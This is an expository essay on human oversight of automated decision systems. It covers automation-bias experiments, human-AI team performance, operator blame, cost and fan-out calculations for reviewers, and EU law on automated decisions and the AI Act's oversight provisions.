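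Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or miss what it omits, without checking enough. It matters most when the machine is wrong but appears to be working, because a breakdown is obvious.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, partly because the AI product was simulated. The drop among the most experienced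 radiologists is still striking because they had the knowledge to reject the wrong suggestions.

Current AI models can also cite sources for their answers, which should make the answers easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

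Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The most informative cases for oversight are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong:

| The physician's view of CORA's citations | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |

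Chanda and colleagues do not regard this as blind deference, because physicians resisted most of the wrong answers and adopted most of the right ones. But physicians resisted a wrong answer much less when a citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the experiment did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found a wrong answer plausible may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

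Other work suggests that automation bias is uncommon. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found it in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect such an effect. It did seem to make the bias more severe.

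A low percentage can be misleading here because it depends on what researchers divide by. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up 23 right answers, or 3% of their 736 decisions. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right and the machine was wrong, they gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. The first rate measures how often harm occurs, but a ministry that keeps an officer to catch the system's mistakes needs the second rate, which measures how well a person works as a safeguard.

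People also defer more when disagreeing takes more effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Officers who can accept a decision with one click but must explain a refusal in writing are therefore likely to approve it, even if they try to be careful.

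### A person and a machine together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Supporters of oversight often assume instead that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and it did relatively better when the task was to create something. It also tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

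That last result is a problem for oversight of the systems organisations most want to buy, those that make better decisions than their staff. To gain from combining her judgement with the system's, a reviewer has to know when to trust each, which takes a different skill from deciding the case.

Those experiments predate current AI models, but later medical trials have produced a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In their 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion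 before or after theirs, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

The CORA experiment seems to fit this pattern, although Chanda and colleagues designed it to study reliance. On 192 of the questions, at least one citation supported 80.2% of CORA's answers. CORA was right on 92.9% of those and 65.8% of the rest, which works out to about 87.5% overall. The physicians' final answers were right 82.6% of the time on a larger set of questions that included these 192. If the other questions were about as difficult, the physicians gave about five more wrong answers per hundred than CORA would have given alone.

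So the hypothetical reviewer who raised an agency's error rate from 2% to 3% is realistic, at least for some kinds of work. Comparing people with automated systems on written questions is less fair to people when real cases do not arrive in that form. A physician in a clinic examines the patient, notices what the referral letter left out and decides what to ask next, and a multiple-choice test measures none of this. Still, an agency that keeps a person involved for accuracy should have evidence that this helps.

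### Making institutions justify the system first

Governments have mostly required human oversight of algorithms without evidence that people can do it well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by automated means, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence is against this.

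*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing an algorithm's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people anchored on the score. Requiring a person to make the decision would not have prevented this, since people were already making the decisions in the experiment.

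Green thinks oversight policies can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. They make a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable, because any objection can be answered by saying that a person makes the final decision. They also let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the staff who use the system. An agency could then rely on an untested safeguard to justify buying a system it would never have trusted to work alone.

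He proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before adopting it. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One objection is that agencies would be judging their own purchases and might commission weak studies that favour them. Public review is supposed to prevent this, but few members of the public can assess an experiment on caseworkers. The proposal would also slow down harmless systems unless it applied mainly to serious decisions. Green is still right to put the burden on agencies, because a benefits office can measure how many wrong refusals its officers catch and an applicant cannot.

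### The operator who takes the blame

When oversight fails, the blame often falls on the person who was supposed to watch the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*, a term the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies also uses. Like a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, the operator protects the technological system and the company behind it from blame, even if she had little control over what the system did.

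On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, had been looking at her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car was driving itself, and had reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

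The Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

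Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The Board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had real control over the outcome. Looking at a phone is also a serious failure in someone whose job is to watch. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Anyone who had read Bainbridge could have predicted that a lone operator would stop paying attention to a car that usually drove well. Uber, unlike Vasquez, could have kept the second operator or the emergency brake. She deserved some blame, but bringing criminal charges against her alone did not reflect how control was divided between her and Uber.

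*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people generally tend to blame the human in such a pair, which the criminal case doesn't show. The experiments had 1,801 online participants, all native English speakers. They read about a bank team that processed loan applications, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. An internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the text did not say which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on one particular human employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

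| Experiment | Participants | The employee is | Average with an AI teammate | Average with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination | 302 | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2. Falsified finances | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 65 or 66 | 51 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3. Loans too large to repay | 296 | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4. Discrimination | 601 in both versions | The participant | 56 | 45 |
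| 4. Discrimination | | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

The employee received between 7 and about 14 more points with an AI teammate than with a human one. (Nyilasy and colleagues give two slightly different averages for the falsified finances.) The size of the harm made no significant difference. Participants who imagined being the employee also accepted more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, though people usually try to avoid blame. In the second experiment, participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

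Nyilasy and colleagues say that an even split was the only reasonable answer because the text gave no reason to blame either member, but this is questionable. Anyone who believes a machine can't be responsible for anything should rate the employee's responsibility at 100, and the averages were far below that. Participants seem to have treated the AI as a partner that bears a smaller share, although in the first experiment they assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

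The experiments are also less relevant to Tempe than they first appear. Participants assigned blame on a scale between the employee and the teammate, so they could not blame the bank that set up the team or the company that supplied the AI. The experiments show that blame moves from a machine to the person beside it, while Elish is mainly concerned with blame that moves from a company to its operator. All the scenarios took place in a bank, the researchers did not preregister the studies, and participants only judged an imaginary case. Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect could help prevent responsibility gaps, but they warn employers that it could lead to unfair blame. The warning seems more important, since an employee who already feels responsible for the AI's mistakes is less likely to ask who chose the AI.

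### When oversight works

These results depend heavily on how the work is arranged, and they do not show that people are useless as supervisors. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study saw that the sources did not support CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases.

People need enough time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge thought operators could shut a plant down by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they investigated. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the plant. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. A misread payslip can go unnoticed in the same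 way, because the refusal letter it produces looks like any other.

Supervisors also need an independent way to check the machine's work, since the system's own account is often a poor substitute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. With an existing display that listed every step, participants missed small errors that had serious effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Explanations do not reliably prevent errors either. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence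 of humanness*, a paper on medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

A second machine can provide the independent check, but only if it does not fail at the same time as the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in a simulation where people looked for aircraft that might come into conflict. A simple aid that highlighted aircraft could help when a more automated aid failed. When the highlighting was also wrong, people were worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. In the benefits office, a second program that read payslips the same way as the first would make the same mistakes.

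People may also supervise better if they form their own view before seeing the machine's. The physicians in the CORA experiment had to commit to an answer first, and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* resisted advice that contradicted their first assessment. Neither result proves that the order matters, and the pathologists resisted good advice as well as bad. Working this way also loses much of the time that automation was supposed to save, so it suits a few serious cases better than all 400 applications.

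Supervisors have to keep the skills they need to disagree with an automated system. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most investment in training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. Such cases should be kept out of live work, because Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if somebody makes it fail more often to keep them alert. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which physicians may have gained more from language models when they also received training in AI.

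Even a skilled, well-informed reviewer can be ineffective if her employer punishes her for using her judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that reviewers must know they may override the system, and that doing so must not harm their careers when they have throughput targets to meet. A reviewer whose manager counts completed files falls behind each time she stops to question one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing for this by examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they could change outcomes.

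Organisations will have to do much of this testing themselves. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on the oversight of AI either uses artificial tasks under controlled conditions or is largely conceptual, so a benefits office can't look up how its own officers will perform. In a training session with the usual time limits, it could test them on 200 old applications whose correct outcomes it now knows, including 50 that the system wrongly refused. If the officers caught ten of the 50, they would have missed four out of five wrong refusals. The office should also count how many of the system's 150 correct decisions they overturned, because officers who overturned every decision would catch all 50 errors.

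## Designing the division so that someone can answer for the result

If a benefits office finds that its officers catch only one wrong refusal in five, it can give them more time, training or information. It should also ask whether it is fair to hold them responsible for the four they miss. Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property, an officer's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability, which includes her time, tools and staff as well as her skill. She exercises control when she has enough ability and authority and uses them.

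A loan officer has more responsibility than authority if people blame her for refusals she can't overrule. Lee and colleagues found bank staff in this position. Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the automated loan system had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the decision, and they still had to explain the decision to the customer.

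The officer has more authority than ability if she can overrule any refusal but sees only the applicant's name and the system's recommendation. She could reverse the refusal caused by a misread payslip, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to.

These officers need different remedies. The one without power should either be allowed to overrule the decision or be relieved of blame, which should then pass to whoever can overrule it. The officer who lacks information needs to see the payslip. Otherwise, the office should stop counting her veto as a safeguard. Showing the payslip to the powerless officer would help her explain a wrong refusal, but she still couldn't correct it.

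These two limits protect people with little power but place no obligations on people with a lot of it. A supplier who can change the system overnight satisfies both limits even if they answer for nothing. The rule should therefore also require that whoever has more control carries more of the responsibility.

### When a human check is worth its cost

An officer who checks refusals before they go out will correct some errors and introduce others. If only these effects count, the check is worthwhile when:

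**error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught − harm from correct decisions overturned > cost of the check**

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of the system's refusals are wrong and that each wrong refusal causes a loss of £5,000. The officer catches 30% of the wrong refusals. She also overturns 1% of the correct ones, and each of those costs £2,000 in payments to someone who doesn't qualify. She spends ten minutes on each file and costs the office £20 an hour, so each check costs £3.33. The table compares her with an officer who catches 15% of the wrong refusals.

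| For every 1,000 refusals | 30% caught | 15% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 6 | 3 |
| Loss avoided | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Harm from overturning them | £19,600 | £19,600 |
| Gain before the cost of checking | £10,400 | −£4,600 |
| Cost of checking | £3,330 | £3,330 |
| Net gain | £7,070 | −£7,930 |

If the officer catches 30% of the errors, the check gains £10.40 per refusal before its cost and £7.07 after it. At 15%, it does more harm than good even before its cost. The officer has to catch about 23% of the errors to cover the cost of the check, so catching one in five is not enough.

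The better officer makes the office less accurate, because she corrects six errors and introduces almost ten. Her check is still useful because a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong payment, but an agency that looked only at accuracy would abolish it.

The same check can become harmful as the system improves. If the error rate falls to 1%, the officer prevents £15 of loss and causes £19.80 of harm per refusal. With the other figures unchanged, the check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.5%. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly says that when information is very complex, a user who doesn't understand it may introduce errors that an agent working alone would have avoided.

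Shortening checks can cost more than it saves. In this example, cutting each check from ten minutes to two would save £2.67, but every percentage point of errors caught is worth £1 per refusal, so the saving disappears if the officer's catch rate drops by three points. Automation bias could easily cause a drop of that size when she has only two minutes to decide whether the machine is wrong.

Checking fewer files can work better. If the 100 refusals with the lowest confidence scores contain 12 of the 20 errors, an officer who checks only those, with the same 30% and 1% rates, produces a net gain of nearly £16,000, more than twice the gain from checking all 1,000. This depends on the system giving low scores to the refusals it gets wrong. It may misread a fortnightly payslip as weekly and still give the refusal a high score, in which case the officer will never see it.

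The calculation uses an average loss, although the harm from a wrong refusal can range from a week's inconvenience to a family losing its home. Somebody has to decide what losing a home is worth in pounds. The calculation also leaves out the value of what an officer learns by reading files, such as that many wrong refusals involve the same kind of payslip.

Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the value of having someone who can answer for the decisions. Of the 1,000 people refused, 980 were refused correctly, and the calculation gives no value to explaining those refusals to them. People may also care about who decides. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) cites work by Diebel and colleagues, who found that people see decisions left entirely to AI as less fair than decisions that involve a person, and that this reduces their trust in the responsible official.

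That is a real drawback of removing the officer, but a check that makes outcomes worse is a poor way to earn trust. An office whose check fails the calculation should normally drop it and use appeals to keep someone answerable. If it keeps the check for fairness, it should say so and report how many extra wrong decisions the check causes.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Checking also takes time away from other systems. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it can work while its user ignores it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use this to calculate the largest number of robots one person can manage, known as fan-out:

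**maximum number of systems = unattended working time ÷ checking time + 1**

Suppose a system can work unattended for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of checking. While it works, its supervisor can check five others like it, so she can supervise at most six. If each check takes 25 minutes, she can check only two others, and her limit is three. At either limit, checking leaves her no time for a break or an emergency.

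Crandall and colleagues define unattended time as how long a robot can be left before its performance falls below a threshold that someone has to choose. If a ministry raises its standard and the unattended time falls from 50 minutes to 20, a supervisor who spends ten minutes on each check can manage three systems instead of six, so the ministry needs twice as many supervisors for the same number of systems.

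The formula applies to identical systems that work independently. In a mixed group, each system must be able to run alone long enough for the supervisor to check all the others. If three systems each need ten minutes of checking but one can run alone for only 15 minutes, one supervisor cannot manage the group, because checking the other two takes 20 minutes, however long those two can run alone.

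In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide a robot's activity time by its interaction time. By this measure a person can drive only one car at a time, because a car needs steering almost the whole time it is moving. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup. The two formulas agree if a machine keeps working while someone checks it. If it stops for the check, six systems that each need ten minutes of checking for every 50 minutes of work amount to five working at any moment.

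Olsen and Wood first tried to measure unattended time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were too high, because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. A supplier's figure for how long its system can run alone may be too high for the same reason.

They also divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what to do, and giving the command. The time needed to choose and recall should grow with the number of robots. Suppose each check takes ten minutes when a person oversees one system, and a minute longer for each system added. If each system can run unattended for 50 minutes, the person can oversee at most four, compared with six if every check took ten minutes.

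The simple formula is therefore too optimistic for most real work. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator controlling several drones and counted the time the drones spent waiting for her. Including this time cut the number of drones she was predicted to handle by up to 67%, mostly because of delays when she had lost track of the situation. Even when she only had to deal with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also found older models too optimistic, because they don't separate what the robot can do from how its supervisor divides her attention. A supervisor can handle more robots if they are grouped, but she sees and directs each one less well.

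Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026) applies it to decide how many drones to give each pilot in an experiment. A drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. A take-off took about five seconds of the pilot's time, and a new flight path took about 51. The mix of tasks therefore affects how many drones a pilot can handle as much as the drones' reliability does.

Programmers who use AI agents seem to have reached similar numbers by trial and error. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers at their research organisation, and eight of them usually ran three coding sessions at once. In a separate test with 16 developers, a dashboard for tracking agents raised the rate of completed tasks by 63% and let people supervise about one more agent at their busiest. It didn't significantly improve their sense of control or how well they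 thought they could redirect the agents. An employer who judged supervision only by output would miss whether people feel in control of the agents.

The limit would be much lower if supervisors had to read everything the agents wrote. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write code five to seven times faster than people can read it. If agents are five times faster, 50 minutes of output takes 250 minutes to read, and the formula gives a limit of 1.2 agents. A person could then supervise only one agent, which would be idle most of the time. Anyone who supervises several must be relying on samples, tests or summaries, and their employer should know which of these they use.

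### Approval by stakes and reversibility

Since human attention is limited, the office should spend it on decisions that could do serious or lasting harm. Safin and Balta describe several ways to do this. A *checkpoint* always stops the process at a fixed step, however confident the system is. With *escalation*, the system stops when it judges that it can't proceed reliably. *Write staging* keeps an action as a draft until somebody commits it, which makes an irreversible action reversible for a while. The office might combine them like this:

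| Decision | If it is wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Change of address | Little harm, easily corrected | The system acts and keeps a log |
| Grant | The office may have to recover money | The system acts, and an officer checks a sample |
| Ordinary refusal | Hardship that arrears can mostly repair | The letter stays a draft for a day, and doubtful cases go to an officer |
| Refusal of a tenant behind on rent | She may lose her home | An officer decides every case |

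The last row needs a checkpoint because escalation relies on the system to detect its own mistakes. If the system also assigns cases to rows, the office should check how accurately it does so, because a tenant loses her protection if her case is put in the wrong row.

Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action itself, so approval does not make a mistake easier to undo. One of their examples is a public organisation that uses AI agents to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first, an expert could confirm each item before it went out. As the system became more accurate, the expected number of misdirected items became too low to justify checking every item, and the organisation removed the checkpoint, though items with low confidence scores still went to an expert.

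This applies the cost rule, though without published figures for the errors or the threshold. Safin and Balta treat misdirected emails as reversible because the people who receive them can correct the mistake. That is reasonable for a receipt, but less so for a medical letter, because forwarding it to the right department does not undo its disclosure to the wrong one.

Their other example, a tool that matches projects with public funding, lets the applicant do part of the checking. Before the search begins, she sees the location, project type and amount that the system has taken from her description, and she can correct them. A benefits office could do the same cheaply. The woman who earns £600 a fortnight would notice at once if the screen showed £600 a week, whereas an officer might approve the refusal without checking the figure.

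In the same tool, an agent turns the written conditions of funding programmes into rules that a computer can apply, without anyone approving each one. The rules run in an isolated environment, so a faulty rule can't damage other systems, and someone can rewrite it later. But until then, it could mislead every applicant to that programme. Scrutiny of a decision should therefore depend partly on how many cases it will affect, so a change to an eligibility rule deserves more scrutiny than any single refusal.

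### Handing over and stopping

People need time to take over from a machine, so HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, designed its cars to prompt the driver to take over before the automation reached its limits. The car kept control until it detected signs that she had done so, such as her hands on the wheel together with pressure on the steering or a pedal. If she didn't respond, the car stopped safely.

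HAVEit's designers knowingly broke the matching rule in one respect. A driver could override the car even in an emergency that developed too fast for her to handle, so her authority exceeded her ability. The designers allowed this because the law required that drivers always be able to override the system.

In the benefits office, whether the system hands over early enough depends mostly on how many files the officer has time to read. Suppose the housing records become unavailable at four o'clock and the system passes her 60 uncertain refusals, with letters due out at five. At ten minutes a file, she can read six. A sound design would hold the other 54 letters until somebody had accepted the files, just as the car keeps control until the driver has taken the wheel. If the letters went out anyway, the office would have recorded a handover even though nobody had taken control of those decisions.

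Somebody must also be able to stop the system, and the office must be able to cope without it. If the head of the office switches it off, an officer who reads 48 files a day falls behind by 352 files every day, so the head may leave a faulty system running. A narrower switch would be easier to use. For example, it might hold only refusals that depend on payslips while the rest of the work continued. The off-switch in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* stops everything an agent is doing, which suits an emergency but is poorly suited to a suspected fault.

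### Records and named owners

To help the head of the office explain a refusal, the records should include the system's version, the information it used, any changes people made to its output, and who set the rules and thresholds in force that day. Staff should also be able to search the records for patterns across cases.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, recommend giving each AI agent its own identity instead of letting it use an employee's account. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from people's. If the benefits system refuses 400 people in a day under the officer's login, the log will record those refusals as hers.

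Written explanations are not enough by themselves. In Safin and Balta's document system, one agent summarises each document, and another uses the summary and the output of separate classifiers to write a justification for where the document goes. The organisation gets a readable explanation for every document, but the agent that writes it did not classify the document. The explanation could be plausible but wrong, so an investigator would still need the original document and the classifiers' output.

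Somebody also has to own the system. In a position paper, Koch and Wellbrock propose a one-page charter that names the owner, lists what the agent may and may not do, and explains how to shut it down. A business owner is accountable for the quality of the work, an IT owner for the agent's connections to other systems, a security owner for its permissions, and management for expanding its use. They have not tested this scheme in the field. The division is sensible inside an organisation, but an applicant who is refused should not have to work out whether the cause was a quality problem or a permissions problem. One owner should take every complaint and have the authority to get an answer from the others.

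Koch and Wellbrock also warn against using reviewers as "liability buffers". The warning applies to the named owner too, since a manager who is named on the charter but has no budget to fix the system is in the same position as the powerless officer.

### Autonomy certificates and who sets the level

A buyer may find it hard to check how much autonomy a supplier's agent has, so *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use.

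An independent body would then run its own tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. This body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. For example, a benefits agent certified to draft letters would need a new certificate before it could send them.

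Certificates would make contracts clearer, but only if the tests could distinguish an agent waiting for approval from one that is stuck. A certification company paid by developers also has a reason to be lenient.

A certificate would also describe only the agent, not the office that uses it. Its testers might give each approval request their full attention, while the officer has 400 to get through in a day. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent that needs only a simple approval to make money can be about as risky as one that needs none. A better certificate would treat staffing as part of the environment. It could be valid only if no officer handled more than 48 approvals a day, and an office that cut its staff would need a new one.

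A certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy, but somebody still has to choose the level in use. Lee and colleagues point out that the person who works with an AI system may not have chosen its autonomy, may not benefit from it, and may not be formally responsible for its consequences. They recommend that organisations ask three questions before introducing a system: where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output there, and what those workers will need as a result. They add that somebody should ask who has the authority to make these choices.

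The officer usually doesn't decide which of the system's decisions need human approval, so the record should show who did. If the head of the office decides that refusals no longer need the officer's approval, the log should record the head's name and reason. From then on, the officer should not have to answer for refusals she hasn't read.

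## Laws on automated decisions and self-driving cars

A benefits office can record in its own log who is responsible for a refusal, but the applicant cannot enforce that record. Legislators have created enforceable protections in two ways. One is to reserve the decision to a person, as European data protection law does for automated refusals of credit. The other is to let the machine act and make its supplier responsible, as Britain plans to do for self-driving cars. Unlike UNESCO's Recommendation, these laws are binding, so the outcome of a case can depend on a single word, such as "solely".

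### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to some automated decisions. The right applies only if something counts as a decision, rests "solely on automated processing", and has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree. The Regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

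An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A country could therefore let a benefits office send refusals automatically, provided the law gave applicants these safeguards.

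The word "solely" is an obvious weakness in Article 22. If a click from an employee were enough to take a decision outside the article, a bank could avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, closed one version of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

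SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the others did. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

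If that was right, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, but the CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such "a determining role".

The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank would have to, but it generally could not, because it did not have the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

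In terms of the four stages of automation, the court found that SCHUFA had already made a decision when it analysed the data, before the bank selected an outcome. This matters for cases like the misread payslip, where the mistake also happens during analysis. But the judgment may not cover a benefits office that runs its own system, because the gap that concerned the court arose from SCHUFA and the lender being separate companies. The applicant would probably have to argue that the officer's approval made no difference and that the decision was therefore solely automated.

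The result also depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how strongly banks relied on it. The CJEU set no numerical threshold for this reliance. A score that leads to refusal in 99% of cases plainly has a determining role, but one that does so in 60% of cases is much harder to classify. A bank can stay outside the rule by giving real weight to other evidence, which would be good for applicants, but it could also try to do so by adding other evidence to the file and ignoring it.

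People can challenge a score only if they know something about how the company produced it. *OQ v Land Hessen* confirms that people subject to automated decisions under Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which the CJEU considered this right again in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. Without an explanation, a customer in her position can't tell whether the check used a wrong address, somebody else's debt or a rule she might want to dispute.

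### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach to high-risk AI systems. These include AI in some regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists what a system must enable its overseers to do:

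- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

In the benefits office, the first item might mean warning officers that the system sometimes confuses weekly and fortnightly pay. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where people use it, so a system that sends letters by itself should need more extensive measures than one that drafts them.

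The Act also places duties on the deployer, because even a developer who builds an excellent stop button cannot prevent an office from giving one officer 400 files a day. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version of May 2026, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. If a system for one of the listed uses makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

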